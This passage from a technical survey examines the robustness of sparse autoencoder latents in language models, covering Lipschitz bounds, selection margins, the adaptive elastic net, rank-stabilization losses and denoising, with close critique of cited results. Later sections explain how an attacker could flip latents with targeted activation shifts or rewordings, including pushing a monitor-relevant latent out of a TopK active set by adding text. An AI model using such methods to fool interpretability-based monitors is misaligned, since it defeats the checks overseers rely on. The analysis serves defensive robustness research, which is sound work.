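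These rules are still in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for its SAEs on the Qwen3 language models, partly because it performed well in Gemma Scope. Theory lags behind practice. The feature-recovery analysis in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires a Lipschitz condition that JumpReLU violates, though the paper's experiments include JumpReLU.

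Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, run into the same gap. They study what happens to an existing SAE when engineers prune the language model, meaning that they delete many of its weights to save computation. Let $f(x)$ be the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and suppose $f$ as a whole has Lipschitz constant $L$. If pruning shifts the activation by $\delta$, the triangle inequality gives

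$$\lVert x' - f(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - f(x) \rVert + (1 + L)\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

The assumption holds for ReLU, as the researchers say, but most of their experiments use Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have no finite $L$. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover their main results.

The measurements still show that the average damage can be mild even when the worst case is unbounded. Deleting the smallest half of Gemma 2 2B's weights reduced the SAEs' explained variance from 0.881 to 0.793, averaged over layers. A pruning method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs reduced it only to 0.863. Most scores on most inputs are far from a threshold, so a moderate shift causes few jumps in the output. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the text switched off 61.8% of the latents nearest their thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE, but only 1.5% of those furthest away.

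An attacker can search for inputs where a small shift pushes many scores across thresholds at once. For TopK and JumpReLU, capping the encoder's norm limits how fast the scores change, but not how much the output jumps when a score crosses a threshold.

### What a slow encoder gives up

A code that can't move far also can't describe large differences between activations. Two activations that share a code can be at most twice the reconstruction error apart, as the previous section showed. If the error is at most $e$ and the codes may differ, the decoder has to make up the rest of the distance:

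$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert - 2e}{\lVert D \rVert_2}$$

If two activations are 10 apart, each is reconstructed with an error of 3, and the decoder's norm is 2, their codes must differ by at least 2. In a sparse code, only the directions active on at least one of the two inputs contribute, so $D$ can be restricted to those columns, which makes the bound stronger. The bound is negative, and therefore useless, when the error is more than half the distance between the activations.

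Averaging over many pairs of activations turns this into a ceiling on explained variance. The reconstructions of $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $\kappa \lVert x' - x \rVert$, so for $\kappa \le 1$ the two reconstruction errors, taken as vectors, differ by at least $(1 - \kappa)\lVert x' - x \rVert$. Square both sides and average over independent pairs. The squared difference between two errors averages at most twice the mean squared error, while the squared distance between two activations averages exactly twice their variance. The result is

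$$\text{explained variance} \le 1 - (1 - \kappa)^2$$

An SAE that explains 80% of the variance therefore needs a $\kappa$ of at least 0.55, and one that explains 95% needs at least 0.78. When $\kappa = 0$, the ceiling on explained variance is 0 because the encoder returns the same code for every input. Above $\kappa = 1$, this argument doesn't limit explained variance, so a cap alone need not ruin reconstruction.

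Telling similar features apart is more demanding. Take two dictionary directions of length 1 with cosine $c$. A good encoder should represent an activation that contains only the first by turning on latent 1 alone, and likewise for the second and latent 2. At strength 1, the two activations are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart and the two codes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so

$$L \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c}}$$

Cleanly separating the example's two directions, whose cosine is 0.6, takes a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.58. The example's ReLU encoder has a constant of only 1.31, so it can't do this. Without a bias, it leaves latent 2 active at 0.6 on an activation that contains only $d_1$. Separating directions with a cosine of 0.99 takes a constant of at least 10. Capping the constant at $L$ rules out clean separation for every pair whose cosine exceeds $1 - 1/L^2$, which is 0.75 for a cap of 2. The SAE then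 has to merge such features or leave both latents partly on.

### The adaptive elastic net SAE

A proposal from May 2026 leaves the encoder's norm alone and changes what the encoder learns to predict. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the best sparse code for each activation, the one that would minimise the training loss if one could search for it directly. With an L1 penalty, this ideal code can change very quickly where dictionary directions overlap. They argue that a single-layer encoder can't keep up, and that training responds by letting the affected latents go dead. Their remedy is a loss whose ideal code has a bounded speed:

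$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert^2\right]$$

From here on, $w_i$ is a scalar penalty weight for latent $i$. An L1 penalty combined with a squared penalty is called an elastic net, and the weights make it adaptive. Training keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so simple rescaling can't reduce the penalties.

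The weights aim to remove shrinkage. During training, the method keeps a running average $\bar{h}_i$ of each latent's value and compares it with a reference $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$, the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i + 10^{-5}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The researchers set $\gamma = 0.5$ and keep the weights between 0.01 and 10. A latent four times as active as the reference gets a weight of 0.5, and one 100 times less active gets the maximum of 10. All the weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps, because otherwise a latent that started badly would receive a heavy penalty before it could become useful.

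### Where the bound comes from

The squared penalty limits the speed of the ideal code. Hold the weights and the active set $A$ fixed, and let $D_A$ contain the decoder directions of the active latents. Ignoring the decoder's bias, setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

$$(D_A^\top D_A + 2\lambda_2 I)\, z_A = D_A^\top x - \lambda_1 w_A$$

Only the term $D_A^\top x$ depends on the activation. A shift along a direction in which $D_A$ has singular value $\sigma$ therefore moves the code by the factor

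$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2 + 2\lambda_2}$$

This is largest when $\sigma = \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$. The squared penalty also makes the loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, so the ideal code moves continuously from one active set to the next. The same limit therefore holds between any two activations:

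$$\lVert z^*(x') - z^*(x) \rVert \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

where $z^*$ is the ideal code. The proof in the paper reaches the same constant by comparing the optimality conditions at two activations and completing a square.

Without the squared penalty, the factor is $1/\sigma$, which grows without limit as directions become parallel and $\sigma$ approaches zero. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) handles the same problem in the lasso, which has only the L1 penalty, by assuming that every inactive direction is at least some minimum gap away from being selected.

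### How much the bound guarantees

With the paper's value of $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the constant is about 35, so shifting the activation by 1% of its length could move the ideal code by as much as 35% of that length, which is not much protection.

The squared penalty is also too weak at this setting to affect most overlaps. For two directions with cosine $c$, the smallest singular value is $\sqrt{1 - c}$. At a cosine of 0.99, the ideal code can change by up to 10 times as much as the input without the penalty and 9.8 times with it. The penalty makes a large difference only for cosines near 0.9998. It has more effect on larger groups of overlapping directions, which can have much smaller singular values than any pair. Raising $\lambda_2$ would tighten the bound, but Chaudhry and colleagues warn that too high a value produces dense, uninterpretable codes.

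The larger gap is between the ideal code and the one the SAE produces. The trained encoder is a ReLU encoder whose Lipschitz constant depends on its weight matrix, which the method doesn't limit. The hope is that training the encoder towards a target that changes more slowly will make its own output change slowly. The paper's many metrics cover overlap between dictionary directions, how evenly activity is spread across the latents and how well the language model performs on the reconstructions, but not the encoder's spectral norm or how much its codes change when the activations do.

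The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, training identifies the correct set of latents, meaning every latent that is ever active on the data. This doesn't establish set stability, because the theorem doesn't cover which latents are active on a particular input. The theorem also assumes that the penalty on useless latents grows without limit, whereas the implementation caps its weight at 10.

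### Results against TopK

The adaptive elastic net does well in an artificial test designed around overlapping directions. The test activations came from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions that all shared a large common component, with 16 directions present at a time. At an L0 of about 16, TopK left 97.7% of its latents dead and explained 47.0% of the variance, while the adaptive elastic net left 40.9% dead and explained 50.7%. At an L0 of about 32, the gap in explained variance widened, with 66.5% for the adaptive elastic net and 54.7% for TopK.

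On real language models TopK reconstructs better at every sparsity level. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M and with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | L0, TopK / elastic net | Explained variance, TopK / elastic net | Dead latents, TopK / elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16.0 / 18.2 | 0.680 / 0.632 | 2.3% / 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 32.0 / 33.9 | 0.760 / 0.719 | 13.9% / 1.3% |
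| Pythia-70M | 128.0 / 127.5 | 0.904 / 0.854 | 12.0% / 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 / 34.5 | 0.505 / 0.199 | 88.0% / 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 / 68.8 | 0.580 / 0.400 | 80.2% / 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 0.656 / 0.469 | 80.3% / 39.3% |

Reconstruction is modestly worse on the small model and severely worse on the large one. On Llama, the elastic net explains less variance with about 126 active latents than TopK does with 32. The elastic net has far more live latents than TopK, so the shortfall doesn't come from a lack of usable directions.

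The advantage in dead latents is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers trained TopK without the extra loss term that had helped Gao and colleagues reduce dead latents to 7%. They left it out partly to compare the methods using the same amount of compute.

It is also unclear why the elastic net keeps more latents alive. The paper credits the adaptive weights with penalising very active latents more heavily, which would leave room for neglected ones. But the published formula gives the smallest weights to the most active latents. Removing either the adaptive weights or the squared penalty does make the results worse. On Pythia-70M, an elastic net without adaptive weights had more than 200 active latents per input, and their directions were so close to linearly dependent that the equations for the ideal code were nearly degenerate. The bound applied to that version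 too, since it depends only on $\lambda_2$. Adaptive weights without the squared penalty often collapsed to degenerate solutions.

The evidence on overlap is mixed as well. On Llama at an L0 of about 32, the highest cosine between two dictionary directions fell from 1.000 under TopK to 0.585, so the near-duplicates disappeared, but at an L0 of about 128 it was 0.989. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 32, the 90th percentile of coherence was 0.628 for the elastic net and 0.329 for TopK. The paper marks a higher value as better in its Pythia results and a lower one as better in its Llama results. Under its own theory, overlap makes the ideal code unstable, so lower should be better in both.

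Chaudhry and colleagues did not attack their SAEs or measure paraphrase retention, and they leave tests of whether people can interpret the latents to future work. A fair attack experiment would have to compare SAEs with equal explained variance. By the ceiling derived above, an SAE that explains 19.9% of the variance can have a $\kappa$ as low as 0.10, while one that explains 50.5% must have a $\kappa$ of at least 0.30. On Llama at the lowest L0, the elastic net could therefore be more stable simply because it captures less of the activation.

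## Keeping latents clear of the selection threshold

A cap on the encoder limits how far a latent's score can move when the activation shifts. Whether the latent switches on or off also depends on its margin, the distance between its score before the shift and the selection threshold. If training could make margins large enough, even a JumpReLU or TopK SAE, whose code jumps when a latent switches, would keep the same active set under small shifts.

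### The margin under each selection rule

Under ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent has its own boundary, so its margin is its score minus its threshold:

$$m_i = s_i - \theta_i$$

with $\theta_i = 0$ for ReLU. A latent is active when its margin is positive, and the size of the margin is how far the score must move to change that.

Under TopK, the boundary depends on the other latents. Let $\tau_k$ be the $k$-th largest score and $\tau_{k+1}$ the next one down. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines the margin as

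$$m_i = \begin{cases} s_i - \max(\tau_{k+1}, 0) & \text{if latent } i \text{ is active} \\ s_i - \max(\tau_k, 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An active latent has to stay above the best rejected score, and an inactive one has to beat the lowest selected score. The zeros are there because of the ReLU, which removes negative scores even from the top $k$. (Codes that come from an optimization also have a margin, but it takes a different form.)

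For the three-latent example at $x = (0.9, 0.42)$, the margins are:

| Selection rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Shortest shift that changes the active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 0.9 | 0.876 | −0.204 | 0.204 |
| JumpReLU, every $\theta_i = 0.88$ | 0.02 | −0.004 | −1.084 | 0.004 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0.024 | −0.024 | −1.104 | 0.027 |

### How large a shift a margin can absorb

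As the previous section showed, a shift $\delta$ changes latent $i$'s score by at most $\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert$, where $w_i$ is its encoder row. A latent with its own threshold therefore keeps its state whenever

$$|m_i| > \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

No better guarantee is possible, because a shift directly along or against the row switches the latent as soon as its length passes $|m_i| / \lVert w_i \rVert$. In the JumpReLU example, moving the activation 0.02 to the left switches latent 1 off and leaves no latent active. For ReLU units, the radius in Muthukumar and Sulam's guarantee is the smallest such ratio among the inactive units they choose.

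The ratio is a better measure than the raw margin because doubling a latent's encoder row, bias and threshold doubles its margin, but the latent still switches at the same activations. Unless the decoder directions have a fixed length, training can satisfy a loss that rewards large raw margins by scaling the encoder up and the decoder down, just as it can satisfy a penalty on the encoder's norm by doing the reverse.

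Under TopK, a shift moves the competing scores as well. The difference between two scores changes by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta$. If $k$ latents have positive scores, the active set $A$ therefore stays the same when

$$s_i - s_j > \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{for every } i \in A,\ j \notin A$$

and every active latent also stays positive, meaning $s_i > \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert$. If fewer than $k$ scores are positive, there are free places, and an inactive latent only has to rise above zero, as under ReLU.

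In the example, the rows of latents 1 and 2 differ by $(0.4, -0.8)$, which has length 0.894. Their scores differ by 0.024, so the two latents swap at a shift of $0.024 / 0.894 \approx 0.027$. Karl Li proves a simpler result, that the active set can't change if every score moves by less than the cutoff $\tau_k$ and by less than half the gap $\tau_k - \tau_{k+1}$. This condition allows a shift of only 0.012 here because it doesn't account for how the scores of overlapping latents tend to rise and fall together.

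A single strong latent is more likely to stay active than the whole active set is to stay unchanged. A latent ranked 10th with $k = 128$ leaves the active set only if its score falls to zero or at least 119 lower-ranked latents overtake it. A guarantee for the whole set is limited by the selected and unselected latents that are easiest to swap, and in real SAEs their scores are nearly tied. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap at the cutoff in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and $k = 256$, trained on a one-layer language model. The median gap was 0.0001, and 99% of the gaps were below about 0.0006. The smallest noise they added to scores during training had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is 80 to 540 times as large as these gaps. Scores near the cutoff can be less crowded in larger models with a smaller $k$, but a proof that covers the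 whole active set will probably allow only tiny shifts for any SAE of this kind.

### Retention falls as k grows

Huang and colleagues measured how crowding affects whether latents stay active under ordinary rewording. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They measured paraphrase retention separately for common latents, which were active on at least half of all activations, and rare latents, which were active on between 0.5% and 5%.

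Engineers who scale up an SAE usually increase its width and $k$ together. Going from 3,072 latents with $k = 32$ to 12,288 with $k = 128$ lowered the retention of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585, while common latents stayed near the ceiling (0.998 and 0.956). To separate the two factors, the researchers trained SAEs at every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, with three random seeds each. These are the averages over widths:

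| | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Inputs with a gap at the cutoff below 0.01 | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Averaged over $k$, retention was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAE to the widest, so width had little effect. Raising $k$ improved reconstruction, reducing squared error at the largest width from 1.35 to 0.89, but it made rare latents less stable.

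Huang and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. A few latents score far above the rest, but scores further down the ranking are closer together, so a larger $k$ puts the cutoff in a denser region. They tested this by sorting the selected latents of the $k = 128$ SAE into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% of latents dropped out after a rewording, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it, and the rate fell steadily in between.

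Margin clearly predicts dropout, but probably less sharply than the contrast between 94.1% and 0.6% suggests. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 paraphrase pairs, so they seem to include every latent in the top $k$. Some of these have negative scores, so the ReLU had already set them to zero and no rewording could make them drop out. The paper also reports that a dropped latent had a smaller margin than a kept one 72.8% of the time at layer 8 and 74.7% to 85.0% of the time at six other layers, whereas the eight groups alone would imply about 90%.

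The experiment also doesn't rule out a less interesting explanation for the effect of $k$. Retention is an average over active latents, and a larger $k$ adds weak ones to the average. In the $k = 128$ SAE, the two groups of latents with the largest margins had average ranks of 10 and 26, and they dropped out 0.6% and 8.0% of the time, respectively. The strongest latents could be just as stable at $k = 128$ as at $k = 32$. If so, a large $k$ does little harm to someone who reads only the top 30 latents but a lot to someone who reads the whole list.

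The share of inputs with a small gap also does not track retention when something other than $k$ changes. Training the widest SAE on 10 million activations instead of 200,000 reduced that share from 66.5% to 54.0%, but retention of rare latents fell from 0.793 to 0.585.

Two measurement choices affect all of these numbers. The researchers averaged each text's activations over its tokens and encoded the average, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. The frequency bands also leave out most of the dictionary. Of the 11,892 live latents in the widest SAE, only 3,134 were active on at least 0.5% of activations. The other 8,758 include the very specific latents that people build wide SAEs to find.

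Lowering $k$ also has drawbacks. It makes reconstruction worse, and *Sparse but Wrong*, listed below with the work on thresholds, states in its subtitle that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

### Why widening every margin fails

If small gaps at the cutoff cause the trouble, one could add a loss that penalises inputs whose gap is too small. Huang and colleagues tried this with their global margin objective. It cut the share of inputs with a gap below 0.01 from 54.0% to 26.8%, but squared error rose from 0.880 to 3.584, live latents fell from 96.7% to 73.2% of the dictionary, and retention of rare latents also fell.

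The worked example suggests why. Training could open a gap of 0.1 between latents 1 and 2 by lowering latent 2's bias by 0.076. But a TopK latent's value is its score, so this would also subtract 0.076 from latent 2 on every input where it should be active, making the reconstruction worse. A latent that only just makes the top $k$ on a few inputs might never be selected again. Training could instead raise latent 1's score, but that would make its value too large. Feature strengths vary continuously from text to text, so some inputs always fall near a tie, and a linear encoder can't move them away from it without distorting others.

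The global objective raised the average gap from 0.024 to 0.060, but this was also too small to help because rewordings move latents much further. Even latents with margins between 0.34 and 0.56 left the top $k$ 83% of the time.

A much smaller SAE does better on all four measures than the wide one trained with the global margin objective. In a single training run, an SAE with 768 latents and $k = 16$ had a squared error of 2.786, 97.1% live latents, a retention of 0.795 for rare latents, and a gap below 0.01 on 3.7% of inputs. If the reconstruction error of the global margin objective is acceptable, the smaller SAE is the better choice.

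### Pairwise rank stabilization

Huang and colleagues' own proposal leaves most gaps alone. It uses pairs of texts with the same meaning and acts only when a latent that was active on the original falls too far down the ranking on the paraphrase. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction loss on a batch of single-token activations.
2. Take a pair $(x, x')$, the averaged activations of a text and its paraphrase, and list the latents $A(x)$ that are active on the original.
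3. On the paraphrase, find the $R$ latents that just missed selection, ranked $k+1$ to $k+R$. Call this group $H$.
4. Combine their scores into one soft boundary:

$$B(x') = T\left(\log \sum_{j \in H} e^{s_j(x')/T} - \log R\right)$$

5. Penalise every latent in $A(x)$ whose score on the paraphrase doesn't exceed the boundary by a target margin $m_0$, and add the average penalty to the loss with weight $\lambda$:

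$$\frac{\lambda}{|A(x)|}\sum_{i \in A(x)} \max\bigl(0,\; m_0 - (s_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

The boundary always lies between the average and the maximum of the $R$ scores. With the paper's temperature of $T = 1$, it is close to the average when those scores are close together. It is meant to spread the correction over several competitors instead of pushing down only the one nearest the cutoff. The chosen settings were $R = 8$, $m_0 = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.004$.

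The loss doesn't require the latent to return to the top $k$. A latent ranked just below the cutoff can already be 0.01 above the soft boundary, because it has one of the highest scores in the group that defines the boundary. The penalty mostly affects latents that have fallen further. In the examples the researchers inspected, the median rank of a dropped rare latent on the paraphrase was 158, well below the boundary group at ranks 129 to 136.

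They compared this loss with seven others on 148 validation pairs, using five random seeds for each. Paraphrase consistency asks for the same active set on both texts, contrastive alignment pulls the two codes together, and the others widen gaps in one way or another:

| Added loss | Retention of rare latents | Squared error | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
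| Contrastive alignment | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Global margin and consistency | 0.432 | 3.566 | 73.4% |
| Hinge on the gap at the cutoff | 0.580 | 0.889 | 96.6% |
| Gap to a soft boundary | 0.586 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Soft boundary, rare latents only | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the method or its settings, rank stabilization raised retention from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points. Reconstruction and the number of live latents barely changed. The gain was smaller than on the validation pairs, as expected, because the researchers had used those pairs to pick the best of sixteen settings. All sixteen had improved retention there, by between 4.9 and 12.3 points. The share of inputs with a small gap stayed at 54%, so the method helps latents stay selected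 without making the cutoff less crowded.

The comparison with rival losses is less secure. The researchers tested only the baseline and rank stabilization on new pairs. They report a sweep of settings for their own method but none for the rivals, and paraphrase consistency, at +7.1 points, did better than four of the sixteen settings in that sweep. The validation figures for rare latents also come from only 918 cases, about six per pair. Elsewhere, the paper reports a retention of 0.454 instead of 0.585 for the same baseline, under what it describes as the same procedure. Relative to 0.454, the global margin objective lowers retention by 3 points instead of 15.6, but it damages reconstruction just as much.

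A more serious doubt is that most of the gain appears to come from latents that fire more readily on all texts. For each latent active on a text, the researchers also checked whether it was active on a paraphrase of a different text. Retention on the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but activity on the unrelated text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507, so the difference between the two barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.248. The standard errors are two to three points, so the increase on unrelated texts is uncertain. The baseline rate is also odd, because latents active on at most 5% of tokens were active on 45% of unrelated texts. This suggests that averaging over tokens produces activations that the SAE encodes in much the same way.

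The method helped less on other models. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, retention rose from 0.929 to 0.946. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.647 to 0.639, which is within the noise. Huang and colleagues think the method may help more where the cutoff is crowded, since only 18.6% of Gemma's inputs had a small gap. But Qwen had the most crowded cutoff of the three models, with a small gap on 74.4% of inputs, and also by far the highest retention.

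### Thresholds that belong to each latent

Retention also depends on margin in JumpReLU SAEs. The dropout rates of 61.8% and 1.5% in the previous section come from a public Gemma Scope SAE with an average of 67 active latents. Huang and colleagues followed 9,174 of its latents through 148 rewordings. The four groups between those extremes had dropout rates of 48.5%, 28.6%, 11.3% and 3.8%. Across all six groups, about 24% of the latents dropped out. All of them were active to begin with, so these figures don't have the problem of the TopK groups.

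They also model the dropout. If rewording changes a latent's margin $m$ by a normally distributed amount with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Pr[\text{drop}] = \Phi\left(\frac{-m - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. In the group nearest the threshold, the average margin fell from 0.096 to −0.338, and in the next three groups it fell by about 0.4 as well. Some fall is to be expected, because choosing latents that are active on the original text favours those whose scores happened to be high there. With $\mu = -0.4$, the dropout rates near the threshold fit a $\sigma$ of roughly 1. A margin has to be several times larger than that before dropout becomes rare, as the last two groups confirm, with average margins of 4.7 and 16.5.

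The usual JumpReLU loss does nothing to produce such margins. Suppose a latent's score $s$ is exactly the right strength for its direction. Keeping the latent active then lowers the squared error by $s^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so training settles on a threshold near $\sqrt{\lambda}$. At that threshold, keeping the latent and dropping it give the same loss, even though a reader of the active set would want a clear decision there. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a loss of this kind. Its penalty counts active latents, so a latent barely over its threshold adds as much to the penalty as one far above it.

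Some loss terms depend on the distance to a threshold, but they tend to reduce it. The training setup in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) includes a small penalty on dead latents that grows with the distance between their scores and their thresholds, pulling the scores up so that the latents can become active again. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets a latent take negative as well as positive values and keeps it off within a "dead zone" around zero. The sparsity penalty is zero inside that zone and grows linearly outside it, so it pulls active latents back towards the edge, while the reconstruction loss pushes the useful ones out.

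A loss that widens JumpReLU margins appears to be untested, and Huang and colleagues leave it as a separate design question. The natural counterpart of their method would penalise a latent that is active on a text if its score on the paraphrase isn't clearly above $\theta_i$. Training could reduce this penalty by lowering $\theta_i$, which would let in more false positives, so the L0 penalty would have to keep the threshold from falling. BatchTopK replaces its batch cutoff with a fixed threshold after training, so a margin loss would protect a slightly different boundary from the one people use.

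### What happens when one upstream latent is removed

Rewording a text changes many things at once. Karl Li made a more controlled change, using pairs of public SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. At each of 512 positions, he set each active latent at the earlier layer to zero, one at a time, which subtracts its direction from the activation. He then ran the model's next block and checked which latents the next SAE selected.

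On the five TopK pairs, removing a single latent changed the next layer's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent by a tenth changed it in 19% to 25% of cases. These SAEs keep only 16 or 32 of their 32,768 latents, and the largest unselected latent was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, in units of the model's activations.

Latents that entered or left the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. At the median, their values moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as their scores did, because a TopK latent jumps between zero and roughly the cutoff. In a ReLU pair on one of the same models, removing a latent moved some other latent across zero in 69% of cases, but those latents accounted for only 5% of the change.

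Margins alone aren't enough to predict which latents will switch. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, Karl Li ranked the rejected latents by how close they were to the cutoff and picked the top k, where k was the true number of newly selected latents. This identified 43% of them. Ranking by predicted rise in score identified 2.6%, and combining the two identified 85%. We would expect this from the guarantees above, in which a latent switches when the shift, projected onto its row, exceeds its margin.

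Much of this switching seems to reflect the SAE more than the language model. When two latents swap at the cutoff, the reconstruction jumps by about the cutoff times the distance between their decoder directions, however small the shift that caused the swap. In the worked example, moving from $(0.9, 0.449)$ to $(0.9, 0.451)$ changes the reconstruction by about 0.8. On the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from latents switching on or off was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activation, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

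Karl Li also tested whether the switching mattered for behaviour, on a task where Pythia-70M must choose the verb form that agrees with its subject. Including the switches when predicting the new code cut the median error from 0.739, with the old active set kept, to 0.121. But writing the better prediction back into the model, with the old reconstruction error left in place, gave a worse forecast of the change in the model's output (a mean error of 0.285 against 0.146), and worse than forecasting no change at all (0.237). One task on one small model is weak evidence, but it supports the view that a changed active set needn't mean that the model now represents the text differently.

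### From chance disturbances to a deliberate attacker

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Karl Li searched for the most damaging disturbance, so their failure rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker allowed to reword the text can do at least as well as GPT-4o's average paraphrase, and one allowed to shift the activation by a given length can do at least as well as removing a latent that shifts it by the same length.

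Their success rates carry over much less well. If a latent survives each rewording independently with probability 0.9, an attacker who tries 20 rewordings and keeps the worst one will leave it active only 12% of the time. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a search over replacement tokens could usually switch off strong latents that had stayed active under synonym replacement.

A shift of length $r$ applied directly to the activation in a random direction typically changes a latent's score by about $r \lVert w_i \rVert / \sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the activation's dimension. An attacker who shifts the activation by the same length along the encoder row changes the score by $r \lVert w_i \rVert$. To change the score by the same amount as a random shift, the attacker needs a shift only about 1/28 as long in GPT-2 small, where $n = 768$, and about 1/60 as long in Gemma 2 9B. A margin that is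 large enough for random noise can therefore be too small for an attack.

TopK also lets an attacker turn off a latent without lowering its score, by adding text that raises enough other latents above it. A monitor may depend on a latent whose score the attacker can't lower, for instance because the harmful content has to stay in the text, and this attack would remove that latent from the active set, whereas JumpReLU would keep it on. A loss that widens the latent's margin on ordinary paraphrases doesn't guarantee protection against this attack.

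## Training on noisy or reworded inputs

A margin loss protects particular latents at a particular cutoff. A less targeted approach is to perturb the inputs during training and let ordinary optimization find weights that tolerate the changes. This trains the SAE to be stable on average over the perturbations used in training, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for perturbations that make it unstable.

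### How little random noise tests a latent

As explained in the previous section, a random shift changes a latent's score far less than an equally long shift along its encoder row, because the random shift's squared length is spread evenly over all the dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random shift of length 1 moves the score of a latent with an encoder row of length 1 by about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48 \approx 0.021$, compared with 1 for a shift of the same length along the row.

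Suppose the latent is active with a margin of 0.1. An attacker can switch it off with a shift of length 0.1. A random shift ten times as long switches it off only if its component along the row is at least 4.8 times the typical size. This is so rare that a million noisy copies of the activation would contain, on average, less than one example of the failure.

Stronger noise helps only up to a point. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate changes the score by about $\sigma$, but its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. The noise must be about $48r$ long to change scores as much as an attack of length $r$. If the attack is 5% of the activation's length, the noise is 2.4 times as long as the activation itself. Min-max training avoids this problem by searching for a damaging shift instead of drawing one at random.

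### Reconstructing the clean activation

A denoising autoencoder takes in a corrupted input and has to reproduce the clean one. If $f$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ the noise, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - f(x + \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

While the noise leaves the active set $A$ unchanged, $f$ is linear, so $f(x + \varepsilon) = f(x) + J\varepsilon$. Here $J = D_A W_A$ is the product of the active decoder directions and the active encoder rows. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives

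$$\lVert x - f(x) \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of $J$. The noise thus acts as a penalty on how fast the reconstruction changes, summed over all directions, whereas an attacker exploits only the largest singular value. A $J$ that stretches 50 directions by 1 incurs the same penalty as one that stretches 25 directions by 1 and another by 5, but under the second a chosen shift can move the reconstruction five times as far.

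The penalty also applies to the reconstruction, not the code. If two latents have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, swapping one for the other at the same value moves the reconstruction by only 14% of that value, so denoising will do little to prevent the swap.

Training with noise does more for inactive latents. Noise that pushes an inactive latent's score above its threshold adds an unrelated direction to the output. Training can prevent this by lowering the latent's bias, which leaves a wider margin below the threshold. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports this effect in shallow denoising autoencoders trained on small photographs. Their biases became more negative, and networks that started training with noise stayed sparse after the researchers removed it.

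Pan, Wang and Lei, in *Beyond Sparsity*, presented at a 2025 workshop, applied denoising to SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Their aim was a more varied dictionary, since by their count only 85% of the latents in a standard TopK SAE are unique. They corrupt the activation with dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero, and use the loss

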